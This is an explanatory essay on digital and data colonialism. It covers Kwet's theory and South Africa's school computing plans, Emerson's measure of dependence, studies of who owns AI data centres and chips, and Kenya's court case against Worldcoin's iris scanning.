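# Digital colonialism and dependence on a single infrastructure owner

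## What digital colonialism means and how to measure dependence

The scholar Michael Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use the term data colonialism for a social order in which companies appropriate human life through data, much as colonisers once appropriated land and labour. Much of the argument concerns the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, most of them former colonies. Both terms raise the practical question of how much independence societies keep when many of them run on a layer of technology that one party owns.

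Colonialism usually means rule over a territory and its people by a foreign power, which makes the main decisions in its own interest and often from far away. Most colonies had become independent by about 1975. The critics compare digital colonialism mainly to foreign ownership of a colony's ports and railways, and less to foreign political rule. Farmers and merchants in the colony needed this infrastructure, but a foreign owner decided where to build it and what to charge. Independence did not by itself change who owned it.

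The digital equivalent has layers, each of which depends on the ones below. Chips do the calculating. Networks of cables, masts and satellites carry the data. A cloud is a large stock of computers in data centres whose owner rents out storage and computing over the internet. AI models usually run on clouds, and applications, the programs people see, are the top layer. A platform is a service, such as an app store or a social network, through which people deal with one another under rules its owner writes. If a hospital keeps its records in a rented cloud and the cloud company closes its account, the hospital may be unable to open a patient's file even if it owns every computer in the building.

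A substrate is a layer, or set of layers, on which a society's other activities depend. The infrastructure owner is whoever can set the terms for using a layer or withdraw it, whether that is a company, a state, or conceivably an AI system. An owner doesn't need legal title, so a government that can order a company to stop serving foreigners counts as one of the owners.

### From news agencies to clouds

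The worry is older than the internet. In *Mass Communication and American Empire* (1969), the American critic Herbert Schiller argued that exports of American media and communications technology extended US power over poorer countries, many of which had only recently stopped being colonies.

Governments took up the complaint in the 1970s. *Contesting Freedom of Information* (Cong, 2022) tells the history of the campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order. The campaign began among the Non-Aligned countries, which had joined neither Cold War bloc, and from 1974 they pressed it at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Four Western news agencies (Reuters, Associated Press, United Press International and Agence France-Presse) controlled the news that passed between rich and poor countries, and the news poor countries received about each other. The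 wires still ran to London, the old imperial capital, and a message there from New Delhi cost much less than one to Kabul, which is far nearer.

Campaigners thought satellites and computers made matters worse because American firms such as IBM owned almost all of them. The Dutch communication specialist Cees Hamelink warned that private companies abroad now held information on which governments based national decisions. Argentina and Brazil led a failed attempt to extend each state's sovereignty over its natural resources to the information that foreign satellites gathered about those resources. The non-binding principles that states agreed on in 1986 gave a country access to data about its own territory, but no veto over its collection. A UNESCO commission under Seán MacBride reported in 1980 that officials who bought foreign equipment often lacked the expertise to judge it, and ended up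 with systems that were expensive and unsuited to local conditions.

Opponents replied that these proposals would give governments control of the news, and some of the proposals gave them grounds to say so. Many of the campaigning states wanted a right to correct foreign reports that injured their national prestige. Cong, who is sympathetic to the movement, concedes that it largely sidelined the problem of repression at home. Schiller was an exception, arguing that cultural liberation had to oppose domination by local rulers as much as by foreign ones. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and Britain in 1985, and by the end of the decade little remained of the campaign beyond programmes to build communication facilities. The opponents' objection still applies to what is now called digital sovereignty, a state's or community's practical control over the digital systems it relies on, because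 a state that wins such control from a foreign company also holds it over its own citizens.

The phrase "digital colonialism" appeared in academic work by 2000, but few scholars used it until much later. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, in *Colonialismo digital*, a review published in July 2026, searched ten databases for the phrase in English and Spanish and found 51 studies that dealt with it seriously. The search went back to 2001, but all 51 studies date from 2015 or later, and the numbers rose fastest after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The review left out related terms such as "data colonialism", so the whole literature is larger. Of the 51 studies, 36 have lead authors at institutions in richer countries, but this is weak evidence of where the idea came from. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, credits digital-rights activists from the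 Global South with developing and popularising the idea over the past decade, and thinks their work helps explain why scholars in unconnected disciplines began using similar language at the same time.

The term has three meanings across the 51 studies. Some authors use colonialism as a metaphor in which the technology company is the coloniser and its user the colonised, wherever the user lives. Others describe a new stage of colonialism in which corporations dominate whole countries, including old imperial powers, so Spain can count as a digital colony in the making. A third group sees the original colonial relationship continuing, with the same countries on the losing side, and points to submarine cables around Africa that follow the routes of the slave trade. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would reserve the term for this third meaning, and suggest "data extractivism" for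 the metaphor and "digital coloniality" for the new stage.

In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian grants that talk of empire can rouse the public, but thinks it adds little to the analysis of corporate power. He argues that colonial subjects knew someone ruled them, whereas most people never notice the harvesting of their data. Empires also governed through local intermediaries, and they traded as well as plundered. In rich countries, users also benefit, since more than half of Americans own technology shares directly or through pensions and funds.

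The point about shares weakens the metaphor much more than the claim of continuity, because Slobodian limits it to the Global North. His point about intermediaries applies more widely. If he is right, the picture of a foreign owner and a captive nation leaves out the ministries and local firms that sign the contracts, some of which benefit from them even while the country is dependent.

### Measuring dependence

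It is possible to measure dependence without settling whether colonialism is the right name for it. The sociologist Richard Emerson supplied the basic tool. Power, Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations*, is a property of a relation and never of one party alone, so that "X has power" is an empty statement until one adds over whom. He defined the dependence of A on B by two things. It rises with how much A wants what B controls, and it falls with how easily A can get the same thing elsewhere, counting what the alternatives cost. B's power over A is then the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome, and it equals A's dependence on B:

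power of B over A = dependence of A on B

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The power advantage is the difference between the two parties' power over each other. Emerson treated power as a potential that exists whether or not anyone uses it. An infrastructure owner that has never threatened a customer may therefore have a great deal of power over that customer, and a long record of good behaviour does not reduce it.

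Economists had found the same imbalance in foreign trade. Albert Hirschman's 1945 book, which he re-examined in *Beyond asymmetry*, studied how a country could turn lopsided economic relations into political influence. It became a forerunner of dependency theory, which traces the poverty of poor countries to the terms of their ties with rich ones. Hirschman also gave social science its usual terms for a dissatisfied customer's options, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and complaining). He generally treated exit as free, unless loyalty held the customer back, and voice as taking time and effort. With a cloud or a satellite network, exit frequently costs more than voice. The exit cost, which is what a user spends or loses in moving from one provider to another, is the most useful single measure of dependence.

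Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign cloud service is worth 100 a year to a country. The best alternative is worth 70, and switching (copying the data, rewriting software, retraining staff) costs 10. In the year it switches, the country gets 70 − 10 = 60 instead of 100, a loss of 40. If the owner would lose 15 when the country left, dependence is mutual but unequal, and the owner's power advantage is 40 − 15 = 25. This subtraction is more exact than Emerson's account, which specified only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence and left the precise function to be found by observation.

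Even so, the sum helps distinguish dependence on a service from the service's value (here 100), two things that are often confused. A service worth 1,000 creates almost no dependence if its users can easily switch to an equally good one, so a product's popularity is poor evidence that its users are locked in.

The figure of 40 also depends on the country choosing when to leave. In a cut-off, the service is withdrawn from a user who still wants it and has not broken its terms, and someone else chooses the timing. If the alternative takes six months to set up, the country loses the full value of the service for half a year (50), then the gap in quality for the other half (15), plus the 10 for switching. The total is 75, nearly twice the loss from a planned departure, while the owner's loss is still 15. If the country already had a tested backup running, its loss would fall back towards 40.

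Emerson found four ways such a relation can move towards balance, and each has a counterpart in the example. The country can come to want the service less, perhaps by keeping some records on paper. It can cultivate alternatives, which raises the 70 or lowers the 10. One alternative is an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. The owner may come to want more from the country, for example if the market there grows, which raises the 15. Or the country can join with others to deny the owner its alternatives. If ten countries are in the same position, an owner that cuts off one of them loses 15, and it loses 150 if the other nine leave in protest. But each of the nine would lose 40 by leaving, so the owner may reasonably doubt that they would.

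Emerson distinguished these four from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until compliance no longer hurts. A ministry that once objected to storing court records abroad may stop minding, even though the imbalance of power is unchanged. Because this can happen without anyone making a threat, it is perhaps the more troubling process for anyone who cares about plural societies, meaning communities that live by different laws, values and ways of knowing and can keep changing them for themselves.

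The extreme case of concentrated control is a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Owning one layer of infrastructure gives a company far less control than that. Even if fifty countries rely on the company, courts, competitors and its own government may still constrain it.

### Five questions

Real cases seldom come with figures like 100 and 70. Five questions recover most of the same information:

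1. Who owns the layer?
2. What stops without it?
3. What does leaving cost?
4. Who can cut it off or change its terms?
5. Who receives the money and the data?

The second and third questions together stand in for the 40 in the example. They need separate answers because a service's importance doesn't determine how hard it is to replace or leave. The first and fourth can also have different answers, as when a company owns the system but a government decides who may use it. Part of the answer to the fifth shows how much the owner depends on the country, since an owner that earns a great deal there has more to lose by cutting it off. The data, however, can increase the country's dependence. If the owner learns from each user how to improve the service, rivals fall further behind, and the alternative that was worth 70 this year may be worth 60 the next.

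## Michael Kwet's theory and South Africa's schools

Michael Kwet's theory centres on the advantage an owner gains from its users' data. He developed the theory in South Africa while writing a doctoral thesis at Rhodes University on the government's plans to put computers in every state school. He has used the title "Digital colonialism" for the thesis, a journal article and a later essay, all of which make much the same argument.

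Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019), published in the journal *Race & Class*, begins with the software, hardware and network connectivity that every digital activity needs. Kwet argues that US multinationals control these, and that other kinds of power follow, including economic power. A company that owns something people can't do without can charge rent, meaning payment for access, whether or not it does any further work. It can also collect data about its users and profit from that. Since people increasingly work, trade and follow politics through computers, whoever designs what appears on the screen also gains influence over those activities. Intelligence agencies in rich countries get the data through partnerships with the companies. People in poorer countries come to accept American ideas about how digital technology has to work, which Kwet calls tech hegemony.

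The evidence for these steps is uneven, but the role of intelligence agencies is well documented. Kwet's thesis, *Digital Colonialism* (2019), draws on the files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked in 2013. They showed that the agency collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and others through its PRISM programme. Britain's equivalent agency tried to obtain the briefings of South African delegates to G20 and G8 summits, and broke European human rights law by spying on the Legal Resources Centre, a South African public interest law clinic.

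Hegemony is much harder to prove. An official who wants Microsoft Office in schools may have absorbed an American view of what computers are for, or may have noticed that employers use Office. An outside observer cannot tell a ministry that has merely stopped minding its dependence (Emerson's "cost reduction") from a satisfied one.

### Free software, clouds and the data loop

For a long time, people could avoid paying rent on software by using free software, whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The free operating system GNU/Linux, for example, can replace Microsoft Windows. Kwet's essay *Digital colonialism*, written for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, describes free software as a digital commons that particularly benefits poorer countries. He says that Microsoft objected when Peru's government tried to move away from its products,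 and that the company tried to stop African governments from using GNU/Linux in ministries and schools.

An episode in Kwet's thesis shows why the licence matters. Canonical, the company behind a popular version of GNU/Linux called Ubuntu, changed it so that when users searched their own computers, it also searched Amazon. Users were angry, and any programmer among them could legally have published a copy of Ubuntu without the feature. Canonical took it out. Windows users can't legally publish a version of Windows without a feature they dislike. Ubuntu's users had power over Canonical because they could easily have left.

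A cloud service removes this option even if the licence stays the same. The licence gives people rights over their copy of a program, but users of a cloud service never receive a copy, because the program runs on the company's computers. If a teacher writes her reports in an online word processor and the company starts to analyse them, she can't alter the program or read its code to find out what it does, even if the company built the whole service from free software. Kwet concludes that the shift to clouds "nullified" the freedoms of free software. This is slightly too strong, because a school that runs free software on its own server keeps all of them. But the school then has to buy the server and pay someone to look after it, which makes leaving the cloud expensive.

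Clouds also feed the data loop. As people use a service, the owner records what they do and uses the records to train AI systems that improve the service. The improved service attracts more people, who generate more records. Kwet compares this to a colony that shipped out raw materials and bought back manufactured goods. In the thesis, he gives several reasons why newcomers struggle to enter the market. People prefer the network that everyone else is on. Machine learning needs far more examples than a person does, perhaps a million photographs to learn to recognise faces, so a firm with few users has little to train on. Nobody else has as many search records as Google or as many purchase records as Amazon. The established companies also already own server farms, which a rival would have to build.

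The loop is plausible, but it must be much stronger for some services than for others. One of Kwet's examples is a system that needs millions of pictures to recognise the letter A in different fonts. Once it can do that, another million pictures add almost nothing, and a rival with enough data can match a company with far more. The loop should matter most where the world keeps changing, as in web search, or where a record of one person's behaviour improves the service for that person. Schooling is an example of the second case, if software really can adapt lessons to each pupil.

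### What Kwet found in the schools

In October 2015 President Jacob Zuma launched Operation Phakisa Education, a plan to speed up the introduction of computers into all of South Africa's public schools. About 120 people from government, companies, unions, universities and schools had worked on the plan in a four-week workshop, under agreements that barred them from talking about it. The planning method came from Malaysia and has eight steps, which include presenting the results for public comment and then publishing the plan. The government had taken both of these steps for earlier projects on the oceans and on health, each of which produced a report of more than a hundred pages, but according to Kwet's thesis it skipped them for schools. Kwet pieced the plan together from documents and interviews, including some with officials who would speak only under assumed names.

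The commercial side of Kwet's case is fairly solid. When he wrote the Transnational Institute essay, after 2020, Microsoft was the largest supplier and had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments. It had many trainers in the country showing teachers how to use its software, and it had recently partnered with Vodacom, a mobile operator controlled by the British company Vodafone, to offer digital lessons. Google was working with CloudEd, a South African start-up, to win its first contract with a province.

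The training probably creates more dependence than the software does. A province can wipe a tablet and install something else, but it would then have to retrain the teachers. Many pupils have no computer at home, so they learn to use whatever the school has. Kwet expects some of them to become programmers who prefer Microsoft's or Google's tools because they grew up with them. The prediction is reasonable, and it would explain why a company might give children free software.

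The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation, the charity of the founder of the Dell computer company and his wife, offers provinces a platform called Data Driven Districts, which records marks, attendance and "social issues". Schools uploaded the records weekly, and Kwet says the eventual aim was to monitor pupils in real time. In Kwet's earlier Mail & Guardian article, *Big Brother set to watch each pupil* (2017), a district official from Gauteng province explained that the software lets staff look up which child is missing school, which a district office has good reason to want to know. The platform also covers teachers' attendance and how much of the syllabus they have taught, and Kwet worries that officials will use such data to police them.

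Kwet's most alarming claim has the weakest evidence. In the Mail & Guardian, he reported a proposal to require every pupil to have a Microsoft Office 365 account, which would keep sending data to the education department "for the life cycle of the user". The government could then study how schooling affected people's careers. His source was one senior official in the telecommunications department, whom he calls Herman. In the Transnational Institute essay, he attributes the proposal to Microsoft and says it would track only adults who kept their accounts. He doesn't report in either piece that the government adopted it.

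Under this proposal, the data would have gone to the South African government. When Kwet asked Herman whether surveillance might make pupils afraid to speak their minds, Herman replied that "children need to be controlled" and that they could dissent at home. Kwet also describes an older precedent, in which the apartheid government bought computers from IBM and other foreign companies to classify people by race and to run the pass system that controlled where black South Africans could go. In both cases a foreign company supplied the means and a domestic government wanted the surveillance. Removing the foreign company would still leave a government that wanted surveillance, and critics of the UNESCO campaign made the same point about the news.

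It also isn't obvious that anyone forced Microsoft on the schools. South African policy prefers free software in the public sector, and some rural schools in the Eastern Cape and Limpopo already had GNU/Linux. The people Kwet interviewed for his thesis gave mostly mundane reasons why officials ignored the policy. One official in Gauteng imagined his whole department going down with no supplier to call, although companies do sell support for GNU/Linux. Other interviewees thought that politicians liked the publicity of handing out tablets, or that officials didn't know enough to compare the options. Several repeated the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Much of this fits Slobodian's point about local intermediaries better than it fits the idea of a captive nation. Kwet could fairly answer that the saying itself describes dominance, since Microsoft is the safe choice because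 everyone else has already chosen it.

When Kwet asked Marlien Herselman of ICT4RED, a project that brought technology to rural schools, about privacy, copyright and free software, she told him, "I think you want to come with American things to South Africa". She said these were the last things South Africans were worried about, though she later agreed that there was a lot to think about. Kwet treats her answer as a sign that policymakers import Western technology uncritically. But the free software philosophy he recommends comes from two Americans, Richard Stallman and Eben Moglen. If American ideas about technology count as evidence of domination when South African officials accept them, Kwet needs a reason to exempt his own. The best reason is probably that free software lets users change their minds later, whereas a cloud contract makes that expensive.

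Later evidence about the schools doesn't show that the worst predictions came true. According to the thesis, the first results of Gauteng's "paperless classrooms" were a failure, although it was early. By the time of Kwet's later essay, the weekly uploads hadn't become real-time monitoring, and he wrote only that the education department's own cloud might eventually be used for invasive surveillance. In August 2025, Rennie Naidoo, a professor of information systems in Johannesburg, was still warning against AI surveillance in schools. In *Don't let AI in schools become the next e-tolls debacle* (2025), he treats it as a mistake the country can avoid, and fears that it would import foreign systems unsuited to South African values and circumstances.

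### Is the United States the supreme technology empire?

Kwet argues more broadly that "the US is the supreme tech empire" and that talk of a contest between the United States and China is therefore misleading. Outside the two countries, he points out, American companies lead in search engines, browsers, operating systems, office software, cloud computing and much else, while most Chinese companies dominate only at home. He cites the economist Sean Starrs, who calculated each country's share of the profits of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. US firms had 76% of the profits in software and services and Chinese firms 10%. In hardware, US firms had 63% and Chinese firms 6%.

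The comparison matters more with AI, and it now involves hardware as well as software. A school could run GNU/Linux on an old desktop computer, but even an open-weight model, which is in some ways the successor to free software, needs specialised chips to serve many people at once. It therefore matters who has the chips.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three questions that people usually treat as one when they discuss "sovereignty": how much AI computing takes place on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They checked the public websites of nine cloud companies, which together have about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud). For each of the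 companies' clusters of large data centres, the researchers recorded whether customers could rent AI chips there at the end of 2024.

They found 225 clusters, 132 of which had AI chips. These 132 hubs were in only 33 countries, and in nine of those countries the chips were suited to running AI models but not to training them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the study's figures for where the hubs are, and a New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur, republished by the NZ Herald in 2025, gives those for who runs them.

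| | AI hubs on its territory | AI hubs its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 132 |

The zero is partly due to the method, since the researchers didn't include any cloud company from the rest of the world. The European row is more informative. The EU has more hubs on its territory than the United States does, but European companies in the sample run only six. American companies had 63 hubs abroad and Chinese companies had 19, 16 of which used chips from the American company Nvidia, which depends on factories in Taiwan.

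The count records whether a type of chip is available at a site, but not how many there are, which is a serious limit of the method, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges. A hub with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The count also leaves out government supercomputers and the clusters that companies build for their own use.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, weighted sites by monetary value instead. They collected 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, some of them only planned, worth a total of 360 billion dollars. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total value. Chinese companies operated 8%, which made up 5% of the value. The researchers couldn't identify the operator for another 36% of the value, so the American share could be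 anywhere from 48% to 84%. They also think they missed a good deal of Chinese computing, much of which goes unreported.

Both studies support Kwet on the size of the American lead, but they don't support the idea that China is confined to its own market. Chinese companies were the only identified operators in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies. The Chinese companies' foreign projects were concentrated in Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. A government in one of these countries may depend on a Chinese operator for its data centre and on an American company for the chips inside it.

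An empire also needs a state that can use its companies' position, and the evidence that the United States can do so has become stronger since Kwet wrote. Richardson and colleagues point out that a government can claim legal authority over its own companies wherever they operate, so American law can reach a data centre in Nairobi if its operator is American. Washington also has leverage through chips. According to the NZ Herald article, both the Biden and the Trump administrations used trade restrictions to control which countries could buy powerful AI chips. In one deal with the Biden administration, a company in the United Arab Emirates promised to keep out Chinese technology in exchange for AI technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. The US government left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to the chips several months after Kenya's president was the guest at a 2024 state dinner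 in Washington.

A country can therefore have the money for an AI data centre and still need American permission to buy the chips. This is close to what Kwet means by control through infrastructure. But the restrictions also limit American chip sales, which doesn't fit well with his treatment of the US government and US companies as a single "state-corporate" power. The two often want the same thing, but when they don't, a country that depends on both has to satisfy both.

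South Africa is the only African country with a hub in the Oxford count, and it shows how little a country can gain from having data centres on its territory. According to *Thirsty servers, dry taps* (Moloto, 2026), it hosts more than 70% of the continent's data-centre capacity, and the government uses tax concessions and subsidised land to attract foreign cloud companies. The data centres around Johannesburg use millions of litres of drinking water a day while people nearby queue at water tankers. Iginio Gagliardone, a media scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, traces the country's acceptance of these terms to its history with mining, in which foreign investors took most of the proceeds and local people got a small share.

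In April 2026 the government published a draft AI policy, and journalists soon discovered that some of the academic works it cited didn't exist, because officials had used an AI system to write it. Moloto (2026), in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, reports that Geci Karuri-Sebina, a governance scholar at the same university, sees this as a symptom of a larger problem. Foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, and she thinks African leaders are drifting into a new technological subjugation. The draft is at least good evidence for a narrower point, which Kwet made about the schools and the MacBride commission made in 1980, that officials often buy or use technology they don't have the expertise to judge.

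### Kwet's remedy and its cost

In 2019 Kwet proposed that South African schools adopt what he called "People's Technology for People's Power", after a slogan of the 1980s movement against apartheid education. It consists of free software, hardware with equally open designs, decentralised networks and open technical standards. He later broadened the programme in *Digital Ecosocialism*, which argues that most proposals to regulate the big technology companies ignore capitalism, imperialism and the environment, and calls for an ecosocialist "Digital Tech Deal". Others have proposed a more institutional approach. *A roadmap to build a digital stack for people and the planet* would have non-profit international consortia provide computing, put search engines and basic AI models under new public bodies, and require states to end their contracts with big technology companies.

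The main difficulty is that this remedy was designed for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, so a free program written in one country can be used in fifty others the next day. Chips, buildings, electricity and cooling water can't be copied. The NZ Herald article reports that Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is spending 500 million dollars on five AI data centres across Africa and expects them to meet only 10 to 20% of the region's demand. Cassava is buying the chips from Nvidia, and Google is one of its investors.

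A country that builds its own AI infrastructure has to consider carbon emissions and water use as well as money. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) models a cluster of 1,024 AI chips, which is small by the standards of the big cloud companies. The cluster would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's electricity grid, but less than 2,000 on Kenya's cleaner grid and about 400 on Sweden's. In the United Arab Emirates, it would use 34 million litres of water a year with the most water-intensive cooling, though immersing the chips in liquid would cut that by 98%. The paper lists 16 countries, including South Africa, that combine severe water stress with a high-carbon grid. Its estimates are rough because they use national averages, so a well-chosen site could do much better.

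Countries would naturally share costs like these, which makes the international consortium a more realistic version of public control than a data centre in every country. But a consortium that served thirty countries would be an infrastructure owner too, and a member that fell out with the others could be cut off. Its users would have votes, unlike Microsoft's customers, but a country that was always in the minority would have less influence.

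Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, recommends a more modest course called "managed interdependence". A government would map what it depends on at each layer, spread its purchases among several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let it move its data and programs elsewhere. This would not change who owns the infrastructure, but it aims to make changing suppliers easier, which a ministry can often do in its next contract. Kwet would regard this as living with the problem. The companies have also begun to sell sovereignty themselves. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and finds that they do increase domestic control over computing and data but often change how the buyer depends on the seller rather than end that dependence. A ministry that rents a "sovereign" cloud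 may keep all its records inside the country and still need the foreign company for software updates.

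## Data colonialism and Worldcoin's iris scans in Kenya

In Kwet's theory, data is one of several things that companies gain by owning software, networks and clouds. Nick Couldry, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communication scholar at the State University of New York at Oswego, put data at the centre of their theory, which they set out in the article *Data colonialism* (2018) and developed in the books *The Costs of Connection* and *Data Grab*. They argue that companies have found a new resource in human life itself, and that the only precedent for a shift on this scale is the seizure of land, minerals and labour that began when Spain and Portugal reached the Americas.

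### How a life becomes a resource

In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) argue that a company has to appropriate data before it can use it, and that calling data the new oil, as business writers often do, hides this most important step. Oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but a woman's walk to the market isn't data until a company has put an app on her phone that records her route, and has written terms that let it keep the record. The company can then sell advertisers a guess about what she will buy. The comparison with oil makes appropriation look like the discovery of something that was already there. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whom Couldry and Mejias cite, compares this with the way colonisers treated inhabited land as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody.

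Couldry and Mejias use "data relations" to mean the dealings between people and institutions that make data available for profit. A shopper who uses a loyalty card enters into one. They expect data relations to become as ordinary as wage labour, which few workers now find strange. The companies involved extend far beyond social media companies to phone makers, data brokers, taxi apps and firms that track their own parcels and staff. This breadth is one of the main points on which they disagree with Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) treats the problem as a recent deviation that reform could correct.

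They use "colonialism" "not as a metaphor" and define it by what it did over centuries. It took resources from people, made the taking seem normal, and so supplied the raw material for a new kind of economy, as slave-grown cotton did for nineteenth-century factories. They expect data to do the same for a stage of capitalism that they admit is still undefined. This prediction is the hardest part of the theory to assess. Cotton's full importance became clear only in hindsight, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the prediction if nobody can describe the next stage.

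The definition also changes who counts as colonised. Couldry and Mejias, in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, read Kwet as describing the old economic imperialism in the Global South, carried out with new, mostly American tools. Data colonialism has two centres, China and the West, and can happen anywhere, because people everywhere have lives to record. If a ministry in Pretoria pays a yearly fee for American software that sends no data back to its maker, Kwet could call that digital colonialism, but it isn't data colonialism. A British supermarket that profiles customers in Manchester through their loyalty cards is practising data colonialism, but Kwet's definition doesn't cover it because no foreign power is involved.

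The wider definition accounts better for Chinese companies, whose role Kwet tends to play down. But if nearly everyone with a phone is colonised, the term no longer identifies what is different about being a user in Nairobi. Couldry and Mejias say the consequences are worse where data extraction overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism, but this doesn't follow from their theory.

### Terms of service and the Requerimiento

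Couldry and Mejias's best-known comparison is between terms of service and the Requerimiento, a declaration that a Spanish jurist drafted in 1513 for conquistadors to read aloud to the people whose land they had reached. It told them to accept Spanish rule and the superiority of the Catholic Church, and warned that if they refused, the Spaniards would dispossess and enslave them and the fault would be their own. The listeners didn't understand it. Couldry and Mejias see the same problem with consent when people accept long terms of service with one click, without the time or legal training to understand them.

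The Requerimiento most resembles a company's terms of service in its intended audience. It was useless as a message to its listeners, but it gave the conquistadors a legal justification to show other Spaniards. A company that writes forty pages of terms can't seriously expect its customers to read them either, but it may well expect a judge to.

The analogy breaks down because people who refused the Requerimiento faced war, while someone who refuses an app's terms has to do without the app. Quinn Slobodian also points out in The Ideas Letter that most users never notice the harvesting of their data. In that case, the analogy holds only if they have internalised their oppression. That idea is contested, partly because it lets a critic discount whatever people say about their own lives. Kwet's claim about hegemony in South Africa's schools had the same weakness.

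### Worldcoin comes to Kenya

As AI systems get better at passing for people, websites need a way to tell whether an account belongs to a human being who doesn't already have others. Worldcoin built the Orb, a chrome sphere that photographs a person's face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and checks whether the same eyes have enrolled before. If they haven't, the person receives a digital identity called World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded the company behind the project, Tools for Humanity, with two partners. Mureithi (2024), in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*, quotes Worldcoin's hope of "enabling global democratic processes" and eventually of providing the infrastructure for a universal basic income. If those plans had succeeded, a good deal of public life would have depended on World ID.

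To attract people, the project gave them its own cryptocurrency. A Kenyan who signed up in the summer of 2023 received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly 50 dollars. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, describes thousands of people queuing outside a conference centre in Nairobi on 1 August. More than 350,000 Kenyans, a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide, had registered within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. If all of them received the full amount, the tokens were worth about 17.5 million dollars.

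The company had started scanning Kenyans in a test phase more than two years before the launch. Mureithi reports that Kenya's data protection commissioner learned of the scanning only in 2022, when journalists at BuzzFeed asked about it. The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) describes what happened next. In June 2022 the commissioner's office told the company to restrict its processing of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it showed a clear legal basis. The company stopped the Orb sign-ups for a time, but it refused to block its app and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers announced that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The commissioner's office issued the company's German arm a registration certificate dated the next day.

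Justice Roselyne Aburili, who decided the case, called the lawyers' message "utter defiance". That seems harsh if judged only by the dates, since 83 days had passed and the company could argue that the restriction had expired. Its conduct in 2023 is much harder to defend. On 30 May, the commissioner's office ordered both the American and the German company to stop collecting sensitive data immediately. The company disputed the order in writing, and in July it opened sign-ups to the public.

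The Kenyan government halted the scans less than 48 hours after the queues of 1 August. The commissioner cancelled the companies' registrations in September, and a parliamentary committee concluded that they had broken several Kenyan laws. The committee had concerns beyond privacy. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Ad Hoc Committee Report on inquiry into Worldcoin activities in Kenya* records that the committee saw a decentralised currency as a threat to statehood and wanted the government to block the project's websites. Kenyan authorities were divided, however. In June 2024 Sharp Daily reported that Kenya had dropped its investigation, which cleared the way for the project to return.

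The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for the enforcement of Kenya's constitution, had already gone to court with four other civil society groups. Tools for Humanity replied that people had taken part voluntarily and with informed consent, that it had submitted an assessment of the risks to their data, and that it hadn't exchanged any official currency for anyone's data. Its Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, said it had only done marketing.

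On 5 May 2025 Aburili ruled against them. She found that the companies had begun collecting iris and face scans without valid registration or an adequate risk assessment, and that there was no evidence they had met the legal conditions for sending the data abroad. She also held that people's consent was invalid because the tokens lured "desperate and poor Kenyans". She gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans under the commissioner's supervision. Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans' Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office confirmed they had complied in a notice dated 20 January 2026.

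Aburili's reasoning about the money is open to challenge. She concluded that people hadn't agreed freely because they might have felt pressure to accept 50 dollars, but by that standard a poor person can hardly consent to any well-paid offer. Her stronger reason was that Orb operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on the user's behalf. This is closer to the Requerimiento than an ordinary click is, because the company's own representatives supplied the consent that it later relied on in court. The privacy notice was also in English, not Kiswahili. IAPP points out that fewer than 4% of Kenyans have English as their main language, though it is an official language and many more can read it.

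### What privacy law covered and what it left out

Aburili could reach her decision under Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act, without a theory of colonialism. The Act already required registration, a risk assessment, informed consent and safeguards for data sent abroad, but enforcement was weak. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told Parliament that her staff could investigate but couldn't make arrests, and that she had asked for "data police". The maximum fine for operating unregistered was 3 million shillings, the total the company was giving about 430 people to sign up. A court could add a prison sentence, but this posed little threat to executives in San Francisco and Berlin.

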